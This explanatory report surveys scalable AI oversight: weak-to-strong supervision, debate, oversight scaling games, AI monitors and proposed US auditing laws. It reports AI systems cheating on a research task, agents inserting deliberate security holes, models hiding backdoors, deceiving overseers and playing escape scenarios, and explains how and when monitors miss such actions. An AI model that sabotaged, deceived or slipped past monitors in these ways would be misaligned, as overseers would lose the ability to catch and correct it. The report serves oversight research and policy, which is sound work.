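Debate is meant to improve the overseer's judgement, while research on weak-to-strong supervision examines whether a strong model can learn the right lesson even from poor judgement. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, introduced a way to test this by using a small model in place of the human overseer.

They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a strong model on these labels and tested it. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, which gave the best result they could expect. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

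PGR = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model).

Suppose the weak model scores 60 percent, the strong model trained on its labels scores 72, and the strong model trained on correct answers scores 80. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is 12 / 20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 would mean the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 would mean it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

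GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2. Burns and colleagues think this happens because the strong model already has the relevant knowledge, and the teacher's labels only indicate which part of it to use. When they rewarded the strong model for trusting its own confident answers over the teacher's, it recovered nearly 80 percent. But strong models usually recovered only about 10 percent when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to real oversight.

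Burns and colleagues also tried a chain resembling nested oversight, in which each model taught a slightly larger one. It clearly helped with chess puzzles, hardly helped with language tasks, and did nothing for predicting preferences. Researchers still disagree about why a student surpasses its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reviews explanations based on the student's greater capacity, on constraints during training, and on stopping before the student has absorbed the teacher's errors. Without an agreed explanation, it is hard to predict when the effect will fail.

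Weak-to-strong supervision can fail when new examples differ from the old ones. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that the strong model often ended up worse than its weak teachers in this case. They improved the results by learning how much weight to give each of several teachers. This weakness is especially relevant to recursive self-improvement because a system that keeps redesigning itself would keep producing unfamiliar cases.

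Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, got much better results by discarding doubtful labels. They trained a small network to estimate from the teacher's internal activity whether each answer was correct, and kept only the answers it rated highest. On general knowledge questions, a teacher that scored 52.6 percent then trained a much larger model to 87.1 percent, about the same as the 87.0 percent that model reached when trained on correct labels. But the network was trained on questions with known answers, so an overseer who has no trustworthy answers to related questions could not build it. It also became less reliable when the type of task changed.

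The largest reported gain came from nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which worked on weak-to-strong supervision for five days at a cost of about $18,000 in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). They reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers who had spent seven days on existing methods. When applied to mathematics and code, which the copies had not worked on, their best method scored 0.94 and 0.47 respectively.

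So automating AI research can also speed up work on oversight, which could help close the oversight gap. But when Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on a production model in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The automated researchers also cheated. On a mathematics task, one found that the most common answer was usually right and skipped the weak teacher. Anthropic caught this and disqualified the result. It now expects checking automated research to become a greater bottleneck than producing ideas. The 0.97 result also depended on a scoring system that held the correct answers, which nobody will have for the questions where a stronger system most needs checking.

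### A limit on the average rate of harm

Most of these methods concern how a model learns or how a judge assesses an answer. Calibrated Collective Oversight, which Overman and Bayati introduced in May 2026, restricts what an AI agent may do while it works. At each step the agent proposes several actions, one of which is a safe fallback such as doing nothing. A group of weaker overseers rates every action. The method adds up how far their ratings of an action differ from their ratings of the fallback, and treats the total as a measure of concern. It then picks the action with the highest value of

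usefulness − λ × concern.

The number λ sets the level of caution. It rises after a harmful action and falls slightly after a harmless one. If λ is high enough, the agent always takes the fallback.

Suppose an operator will tolerate harm in a share α of actions. Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions the average harm is at most

α + C / n,

where C depends on how cautious the system is at the start, how cautious it may need to become and how quickly λ changes. If α is 5 percent and C is 11, the limit is 16 percent after 100 actions and about 6 percent after 1,000. The result holds even if the agent is trying to cause harm. Poor overseers don't invalidate it either, as long as their ratings distinguish every other action from the fallback at least slightly. They make the agent less useful, because λ has to rise further.

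The guarantee requires a fallback that is always safe and someone to observe the harm after each action. It still holds with random errors in these observations and a limited delay. But if a harmful action looked harmless, λ would fall and the system would become less cautious.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real programming tasks. The agent's most thorough solution contained a deliberate security hole about half the time. Ten weaker reviewers saw each solution and only four files from the project. The system accepted a sabotaged solution in 5.0 percent of tasks, matching its 5 percent target. It solved 14.3 percent of the tasks, compared with 12.0 percent for the fallback alone. The unrestricted agent solved 29.0 percent but submitted sabotaged code 55 percent of the time. The method therefore controlled the harm but gave up most of the agent's advantage over the fallback.

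The experimenters also knew which solutions contained sabotage. A company might not discover the sabotage for months, and by then the code could be part of a new model. Overman and Bayati warn that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. It controls an average and learns from failures, so it suits frequent, recoverable mistakes better than a single change that makes a company lose control of its system.

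### What a regulator could use

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes between training a model so that honesty is its best strategy and catching a model when it says something false. Developers can do both, but a regulator can usually attempt only to catch falsehoods, because the systems and experts that come before it were trained elsewhere.

Public bodies already use procedures that resemble debate, such as hearings where opposing experts testify and appeals by the losing party. Irving and colleagues recommend studying legal argument because courts often ask judges and juries to decide technical questions outside their knowledge. They note that a company's lawyers have to defend the company, while AI debaters may choose their position and may both argue for the same answer.

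A more important difference is that debate training runs for thousands of rounds, and a lie that fails in one round makes similar lies less likely in later ones. A regulator hears a case once, between parties whose incentives it did not design. It can fine a company for misleading it, but only after discovering the deception. An appeal gives the case a second hearing, but perhaps months later, when the company may have replaced the model in dispute. Carro and colleagues could measure how often their procedure went wrong, but regulators cannot, because they seldom learn the correct answer.

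The two sides also need to be about equally strong. If a developer's case relies on its best unreleased model and the critic has only a public one, the critic may miss a flaw in that case. The European Commission has the power to demand the same access as a developer's own employees, and could narrow this difference by sharing that access with a critic.

Elasky and colleagues' finding about single critiques may be the easiest to apply. Before accepting a developer's safety claim, a regulator could pay an independent evaluator to try to refute it. At Boeing, a critic with access to its files and a duty to find faults would have had a reason to press the FAA on the ignored warning about MCAS and its single sensor.

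A regulator could also test its procedure by planting flaws in safety reports from old cases with known answers, then checking whether the critic finds the flaws and officials recognise them. The results with human judges suggest that a panel should record each member's vote before discussion. These measures would improve officials' judgement without requiring them to become experts, but they assume that the decisive point is simple enough for them to check.

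All of these methods also need a standard for what counts as a good answer. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists good human input among the things that debate cannot supply. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael rejects the argument that people could solve alignment by asking a truthful AI what is right.

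Suppose a debate convinces a regulator that a new model has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident and would speed up medical research by a year. The developer's shareholders, patients waiting for a treatment and people living near a laboratory might accept both figures and still disagree about whether to release the model. The debate would leave that decision to whoever appointed the judge.

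## How oversight success falls as the capability gap grows

Most debate experiments use a few pairs of models, so they can show that a method works at one capability gap, but not how quickly it fails as the gap widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied this decline by having 14 language models play four games against one another, both as overseer and as overseen system. It then used the results to estimate how well nested oversight would work.

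Engels and colleagues estimated success rates for AI oversight because other dangerous technologies have numerical safety standards. US rules, for example, require fewer than one aircraft fatality per 100,000 flight hours. The estimated success rates are far below that standard.

### Ratings that predict who wins

Elo ratings come from chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. If the overseer has a rating of E_G and the overseen system has a rating of E_H, the overseer wins with probability

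1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half of its games. One rated 100 points lower wins 36 percent, one rated 200 points lower wins 24 percent, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9.1 percent. Only the difference in ratings matters, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change these percentages.

Engels and colleagues wanted to find out how much a higher general rating improves a model's skill as overseer and as overseen system. They took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. For each game, they also gave the model a separate rating in each role.

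They expected a curve with three phases. Below some general rating g₁, a model can't play the game at all, and small improvements make no difference. Between g₁ and a higher rating g₂, skill rises in a straight line. Above g₂ the model already plays as well as anyone can, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses, who always draw. In the rising phase,

skill = lowest skill + slope × (general rating − g₁).

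A slope of 1 means 100 more points of general rating bring 100 more points of skill. Engels and colleagues first tried this on a counting game in which players add 1 to 4 to a running total and the first to reach 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and the results showed all three phases, though some of the weaker models didn't fit the pattern.

### Four games between unequal players

The four oversight games were:

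- **Debate:** The overseer is the judge. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at winning.
- **Mafia:** Five villagers, as overseers, try to identify and vote out a secret opponent who eliminates them one by one. General ability helped both sides, and the villagers more.
- **Backdoor Code:** One model hides a fault in a program, and the overseer has to say whether the program contains one. General ability helped the model hiding the fault more.
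- **Wargames:** One model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the overseer tries to stop it, and a third model narrates and decides who won. General ability helped the overseer more.

Engels and colleagues fitted lines to these results and calculated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's. They assumed a chain of overseers with the best number of steps.

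| Game | Role that gains more from general ability | Predicted success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Overseen system | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

Elasky and colleagues cite debate as the most successful of the four games. Its success rate at this gap is far higher than the others', but less than two percentage points above chance. A judge who tossed a coin would be right 50 percent of the time, while an overseer who played at random would almost never win the other three games.

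The percentages are also extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest models didn't clearly beat the weakest overseers more than half the time. The prediction that overseers would succeed only 10.0 percent of the time therefore depends on the lines continuing beyond the data. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a shorter account with nearly the same title, adds that success falls close to zero at a gap of about 1,000 points, except in Debate, where judges can always guess.

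### Why some tasks favour the overseer

The fitted lines make it possible to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the gap. Suppose the overseer has a general rating of g and the overseen system has g + Δ. Let a and b be the points where the overseer's and the overseen system's skill lines start, and m_G and m_H their slopes. For a single check, the overseer's lead in skill is

(a − b) + (m_G − m_H) × g − m_H × Δ.

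The difference a − b is the head start the task gives the overseer. If overseers gain more from general ability than the systems they check do, the middle term grows with g, and oversight gets easier as both sides improve. The last term is the overseer's disadvantage from the capability gap, and it depends only on how much the overseen system gains from being more capable.

Suppose the capability gap is 400 points and the two sides would otherwise be even. If m_H is 1, the gap puts the overseer 400 points behind, with a 9.1 percent chance of success. If m_H is 0.2, the overseer is 80 points behind and the chance is 39 percent. If m_H is zero, the gap has no effect, which was roughly the case for the debaters. In a good oversight task, therefore, extra intelligence gives a deceptive system little advantage.

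Good slopes are not enough, however. Wargames had them and still produced the lowest success rate, so its overseers must have started well behind.

In Backdoor Code, more capable models wrote working backdoors more often, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect. The steep slope seems to reflect programming skill more than skill at hiding things, so it might flatten once nearly every model can write a working backdoor. But these programs were short, and the backdoors were often obvious to people. Real software is spread over many files, where a capable model would have more places to hide one.

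### When a chain of overseers helps

Nested oversight tries to avoid a large gap by dividing it into smaller ones. Engels and colleagues assume n equal steps, all of which must succeed, so they multiply the chances of success at each step. If both slopes are 1 and the task gives the overseer a head start of A points, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

(1 + 10^((Δ/n − A) / 400))^(−n).

More steps make each check easier but create more opportunities to fail. The figures below are illustrations calculated from this formula for a gap of 400 points, and nobody has measured them experimentally.

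| Number of steps | No head start | Head start of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |

Without a head start, a single check succeeds 9.1 percent of the time. Splitting the gap in two raises the chance of success at each step to 24.0 percent, but both steps have to succeed. That happens only 5.8 percent of the time, so nesting does worse than a single check. With a head start of 400 points, each of the two steps succeeds 76.0 percent of the time, and nesting does better than a single check. Adding a third step makes success less likely than with two.

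Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best when the slopes are 1 and the overseer has no head start. If the head start is very large, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of the gap, or about nine for a gap of 1,500. In some favourable cases, using several steps raises the chance of success from about 5 to 95 percent. So nesting can increase an advantage the overseer already has, but it can't create one. This is a serious problem for any plan to control very capable AI through a long chain of overseers, because adding steps lowers the chance of success when each check is weak.

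Multiplying the steps' success rates assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues warn that in practice errors at one step could make errors at another more or less likely. If two steps each succeed 76 percent of the time, the chance that both succeed could range from 52 percent, if they never fail together, to 76 percent, if they always fail together. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models AI agents whose failures make further failures more likely, though it treats this as a hypothesis to test. Failures that occur together can be worse for an overseer than the average suggests, because a later check is then least reliable when an earlier one has missed something.

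### A gap that grows while the overseers work

The formula for nested oversight leaves out time. Each step requires people to train a new overseer, test it and decide whether to trust it, and the system at the end of the chain may improve in the meantime.

Take the two-step chain with a head start of 400 points, and suppose that the overseen system gains 100 points during the first step. The first check still succeeds 76.0 percent of the time. The newly trusted overseer is at 200 points, but it now faces a system at 500 instead of 400, and its chance of success falls to 64.0 percent. The chain as a whole succeeds

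0.760 × 0.640 ≈ 48.6 percent

of the time, which is slightly worse than the 50 percent for a single check at the start. The advantage of the second step disappears once the system gains about 86 points during the first.

A single early check covers only the system as it was before it improved, so it is not always the better choice. A single check of the improved system would succeed only 36.0 percent of the time, so a regulator who has to approve the later version should still prefer the chain. If the developer left the system unchanged until the checks were over, the chance of success would stay at 57.7 percent.

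Self-improving AI would also need checking again and again. Engels and colleagues propose measuring the half-life of control, which is the time until the chance of having kept control falls to one half. If each round of oversight fails with probability p, and any failure is permanent, the half-life in rounds is

log(0.5) / log(1 − p).

If each check fails 10 percent of the time, the half-life is 6.6 rounds. A company that built a new generation of models every three months would reach it after about 20 months. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. If the same happened at this company and it built new generations twice as often, the half-life would fall to about 10 months, even if each check remained as reliable. For a chain in which each check succeeds 57.7 percent of the time, the half-life is little more than one round.

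Overseers can improve too if developers put enough research into them. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models a race between AI capabilities and oversight in which a fixed share of research labour goes to oversight. The result depends on that share, how much progress extra labour brings, and how quickly oversight problems get harder. There are no reliable estimates for the last two. The model uses the ratio of oversight capability to AI capability to measure whether oversight is adequate, which the paper acknowledges is an assumption.

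Letting AI do this research also carries a risk. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that if AI systems help write the monitors and logs later used to oversee them, the oversight is no longer independent. In a nested chain, a fault that one generation introduces into its successor's monitor could survive several rounds of checking.

### A popularity rating and four simple games

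The horizontal axis of all these curves measures a chatbot's popularity, a poor measure of general capability. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that Arena ratings are imperfect. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) explains that such ratings tend to reward answers more for seeming helpful than for being correct, and that a single score hides differences between tasks.

Arena ratings can be a misleading measure of capability. ChatGPT-4o was the highest-rated model in the experiments. On the list that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, its March 2025 version ranked 101st, while the newer GPT-5 at a high setting ranked 113th. The top 15 models were within 34 points of one another, which by the Elo formula means that people would prefer the 15th to the first in about 45 percent of comparisons. A model could become much better at AI research while its Arena rating hardly changed, because everyday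 conversation rarely requires that ability.

Carro and colleagues favor general benchmarks because they expect very capable AI to surpass people in many ways at once, including reasoning, creativity and knowledge. They argue that such benchmarks capture more of that advantage than a test in which the judge merely has less information, though they too consider the benchmarks imperfect.

A different capability scale would change what a 400-point gap means, and therefore every success rate at that gap. It would affect the comparison between roles less. Stretching the scale changes both slopes by the same factor, so if villagers gain more than their opponent in Mafia, they still do on the stretched scale. The comparison between slopes is therefore more trustworthy than the success rates, though a measure that ranked the models in a different order could change both.

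The games are also far from real oversight. Engels and colleagues instructed the models to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently. In Wargames the models only described what they would do, and another model decided whether the escape had worked. Even in debate, neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability on one of the four sets of questions.

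The experiments ran from February to April 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated them with current models. Some later work uses parts of the approach. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) applies the idea of a capability gap to negotiations between unequal models. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), Kao and Vats compared 35 Mafia games played by copies of GPT-4o with 28 played by people. An AI model was worse at identifying the Mafia player in the AI games, which they take as evidence that AI deceives more effectively than people do. Since all the AI players were the same model, the comparison can't show how deception changes with the capability gap.

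### Whether better models make better checkers

*FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the main claim. It used AI judges of four sizes to detect deception by AI agents of the same four sizes. Ordinary judges were right 78 to 85 percent of the time when the agent had 7 billion parameters, but only 62 to 71 percent when it had 72 billion. This supports the finding that oversight gets harder as the overseen system becomes more capable.

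Zhou and colleagues then had the judge answer small factual questions about what the agent did, instead of giving an overall verdict, and a program combined the answers by strict logic. Suppose a traveller has a budget of $800 and wants the hotel booking to start on the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $750, but books a flight that arrives on 16 March and a hotel from the 15th. A judge giving an overall verdict might approve the plan for its low price and miss the mismatched dates. The program compares the two dates and rejects the plan. With this method, accuracy stayed between 91 and 96 percent for agents of every size, and even the smallest judge scored above 90 percent against the largest agents.

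That is strong evidence that the design of a task can matter more than the size of the gap, but Zhou and colleagues took the majority verdict of three leading models as the correct answer, so errors those models shared would not show up. On a benchmark of everyday tasks such as food delivery and travel, the method was right only 64 to 82 percent of the time, even with a much stronger judge. Most of the remaining mistakes arose when the AI split a request into separate facts or looked for those facts in the record. The ordinary judge also did not always do worse with more capable agents. On a third benchmark, it did best when checking Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the most capable.

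In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) defines that gap as how far a monitor falls short of the best possible use of its evidence. Xu asked nine models whether an assistant had leaked another customer's data. In the easiest cases, the assistant gave a blood type when the customer had asked for a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every such leak, but the models averaged only 60.9 percent, when guessing would score 50 percent. More capable models did not do noticeably better, although nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. When Xu told the models to check whether the answer was the right kind of information, their average rose from 58.9 to 83.8 percent.

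Other results depend on the task. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a stronger checker was no better at spotting errors on a broad multiple-choice test, where models of the same size from different families did best. A stronger checker helped on trivia questions, presumably because it knew more of the answers. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), AI supervisors watched other agents work and intervened when something was going wrong. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, shared the lead with Gemini 3.8 Flash and finished at least six points ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Both leaders reasoned much longer at each checkpoint, so the extra reasoning may explain part of their success. Only three of the ten comparisons between supervisors were statistically significant.

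*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that success in checking an answer depends on the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the system that produced the answer, as well as on the checker. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), wrong answers from stronger systems pass fixed checks more often. An overseer's advantage on a task may therefore shrink when the next model arrives.

### Choosing tasks that favour the checker

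An institution can rarely match the general ability of the AI it oversees, but it has some control over what it checks and how. In the example with both slopes equal to 1, a head start of 400 points helps the overseer as much as closing a gap of 400 points. A regulator is more likely to get the head start, because it can require developers to present evidence in a form that is easy to check. Acquiring an AI system as capable as the developer's best and then keeping up with every new version would be much harder.

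In practice, this means asking narrow questions instead of broad ones wherever possible. An inspector who asks "Is this research agent safe?" may get a persuasive report. The inspector can get a more reliable answer by asking whether the agent changed any file outside an approved list, or whether a person approved each change to the safety tests. A rule against relying on a single sensor would have been a similarly narrow check on the Boeing 737 MAX.

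Some questions also need different evidence. If a leaked address looks just like the customer's own, even a perfect overseer can't detect the leak from one record. Xu's monitors were right 50.4 percent of the time when they had to imagine a second run of the same request with another customer's data changed, and 90.0 percent when they received the result of a real second run and a rule for comparing the two. To learn whether a model behaves differently when it believes someone is watching, a regulator likewise needs the right to run the model under both conditions, because a more intelligent reader of the developer's logs would not solve the problem.

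The best procedure may depend on how capable the overseer is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreements step by step instead of debating. This raised the weakest judges' accuracy by 6.3 percent on average and lowered stronger judges' accuracy by about 3 percent. The comparison used only one pair of advisers, but it suggests that a regulator should test procedures on its own officials before adopting one that worked for experts.

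Regulators could also ask developers for a measured success rate. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for a company it calls RobotCorp. The case originally assumed that oversight designed for human employees would also work against AI. Nobody could test that assumption, so the revised version drops it. It instead requires the checks to catch a specified share of attempts by a specified kind of adversary, without too many false alarms. Developers would need to measure this rate again for every new model, because a stronger model may get past checks that caught its predecessor.

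A regulator that asks only questions that are easy to answer may miss the important ones. An inspector can confirm that an agent stayed within its permissions and still not know whether its research is sound, or whether the model it helped design has a hidden flaw. If nobody can break such a question into parts that are easier to check, the full capability gap remains, and the regulator would have to accept a low chance of catching a failure or keep the AI from doing that work.

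## Independent overseers and AI monitors inside AI companies

An auditor who visits an AI company once a year learns what the company has done only afterward. Several proposals from late 2026 would put outsiders inside these companies, where they could watch development and sometimes stop it. Senator Adam Schiff, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard and wanted the law to require them. Earlier proposals asked for less. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommended that developers tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risks arising from AI-accelerated research, but this relies on developers to notice and report those risks.

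### Who could stop an AI research project

The most detailed plan comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In *How to govern self-improving AI*, Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) argue that oversight of nuclear power, aviation and finance has always assumed that people can understand the work, keep up with it and hold somebody responsible for it. Recursive self-improvement undermines all three assumptions. They see no prospect of an international agreement to halt development, so they designed an oversight structure for companies where AI does the research.

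Before a project starts, human researchers group the AI's expected actions by risk. Routine work goes ahead at full speed. An action that is harder to reverse, such as changing how the company trains its next model or the tests that model must pass, needs a written justification and a person's approval.

Two AI monitors watch the research model. The first comes from the same provider as the research model and checks every action in advance, since only a model of similar ability could follow everything the research model does. But it may share the research model's blind spots or collude with it, so a second monitor from a different provider must approve all non-routine actions and check a sample of the routine ones. The second monitor reports to an independent panel outside the company. The panel reports to a government body and can do so without going through the company's board.

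Any monitor can freeze a project immediately. Nobody inside the company can prevent the freeze, and only a person on the external panel can lift it. Creating a successor model, or promoting one to take over the work, always requires human approval.

The main strength of this plan is that the developer no longer benefits from delay. The European Commission spent months on its questions about OpenAI's breach while OpenAI kept developing models. Under a freeze, the project would have to wait for the panel, so the company would have a strong reason to answer questions quickly and fully. An official who does not yet understand a problem could keep the project stopped until someone explains it.

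The weakest point is the sorting at the start. If the developer's own researchers decide which actions are routine, they have the power Boeing had when it presented MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Suppose the second monitor checks 5 percent of routine actions. A single harmful action that the researchers have wrongly classed as routine then has a 95 percent chance of escaping it. If the harm takes 20 separate actions, the chance that the second monitor sees at least one is

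1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent,

and it still has to recognise what it sees. The panel could reduce this risk by approving the categories itself, or by checking a sample of the classifications.

Ginns and colleagues tested the structure on paper against five imaginary incidents, each based on something AI systems had done in real experiments. They judged that it would have stopped three of the incidents before they took effect, but they had also designed the structure. The test is better at finding gaps than at showing that a company could run the system under commercial pressure. Stopping a harmful change early also matters more here than in most industries, because once the change takes effect, it may pass to the next model before anyone reverses it.

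### Three bills and a White House deadline

The plan needs a law behind it. Its designers acknowledge that a company must be willing, or legally required, to let a rival's model monitor its research. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

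| Bill | Who evaluates the models | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards before internal or external use |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

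The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the British plan. Its evaluators would test models before a company started using them internally, a stage that the EU's AI Act may not cover. The draft would also let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limit how fast capabilities grow, and require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

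*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill sponsored by two Democrats and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and it would set civil penalties for violations. The emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, those measures would start in December 2028. Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks a model will probably have fully trained its successor by then.

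Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led the original version of the FRONTIER Act. The July 2026 text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, provides for federal oversight of both AI development and deployment. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes three levels of duties under the act. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must report on transparency and incidents. A company with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. If its revenue reaches $5 billion and its AI development spending $10 billion, it must also retain a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment. About five companies meet that last threshold.

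According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, the July version would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that defied a suspension order could face a fine of up to $10 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company in the top group. Executives would probably worry more about the possible prison sentence of up to ten years. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

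Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Congress has about a month to pass it before the two-year session ends and the bill lapses, after which Schiff would have to introduce it again. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill's requirement of approval before release as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. A statute would make the practice harder for a later administration to drop.

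The White House has moved faster than Congress on auditors. In the week to 4 December, its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Few outsiders have done such work. METR needed 11 weeks at Anthropic to answer one main question, so a similar assessment that began on the deadline would end in mid-March 2027. A short deadline may also push companies towards auditors they already know. An auditor's effectiveness depends on its contract, especially on what it can see and whom it has to tell.

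### Who pays the auditor and who hears the bad news

A June 2026 discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act required audits by licensed private organisations. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that if an auditor discovered a potential hazard, the developer would have to report it, which puts the developer between the auditor and the government. In the British plan, the second monitor reports directly to the external panel, so the developer has no opportunity to soften the message.

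Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the leaked text, under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk to it within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. They would report more directly to the government than under the June draft. But the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

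Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers this much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. The word "imminent" is a particular problem for AI that improves AI. If a research model weakened the safety training of its successor, the harm might appear only one or two generations later, so an evaluator who found the change early might have no imminent risk to report.

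Anthropic's draft also lets developers pay their evaluators, provided that the payment does not depend on the results. This prevents developers from paying for a favorable result, but an evaluator who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of such incentives on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a second group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

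An inspector can repeat a smoke reading with a known instrument, but AI evaluations can't be checked that way. Congress could remove much of the evaluators' incentive to please the company by charging developers a fee and letting the regulator assign the evaluators. This would not require any understanding of AI. The July FRONTIER Act takes a milder approach, with licences for verification organisations and rules on conflicts of interest.

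### Whether a second AI catches what the first one misses

All these arrangements need AI to help the overseer, because people could not read every action of a research system that runs day and night. AI monitors would do most of the checking, and adding a second monitor helps little if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose each of two monitors misses 10 percent of harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same action 1 percent of the time. More generally, if each misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

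m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

For 1,000 harmful actions and m = 10 percent, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Harmful actions that both monitors miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second monitor still catches almost half of the harmful actions the first one misses, but more than five times as many get past both as when their misses are unrelated. A weaker second monitor can therefore be the better choice. If it misses 20 percent of harmful actions, but for reasons unrelated to the first monitor's misses, only 20 of the 1,000 would get past both. That is fewer than with an equally capable second monitor whose misses have a correlation above about 0.11 with the first's.

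Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied such overlaps in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Simple agreement is a misleading measure, because two accurate models will agree often even if they have nothing else in common. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

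The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. For example, two models that each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly would both be right 64 percent of the time by chance and would choose the same wrong answer slightly more than 1 percent of the time, for a total of about 65 percent. If they actually agree on 83 percent of questions, their similarity is (0.83 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it can distinguish a confident shared mistake from a hesitant one.

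Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for the models' capability. In one example, a Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as correct 71 percent of the time and a larger Llama model as correct 67 percent of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate. They also found that a strong model learned more from a weak teacher when the two had different knowledge. Across more than a hundred models, mistakes became more alike as capability increased. If that trend continues, using one AI to check another will become less useful as the systems being supervised become more dangerous.

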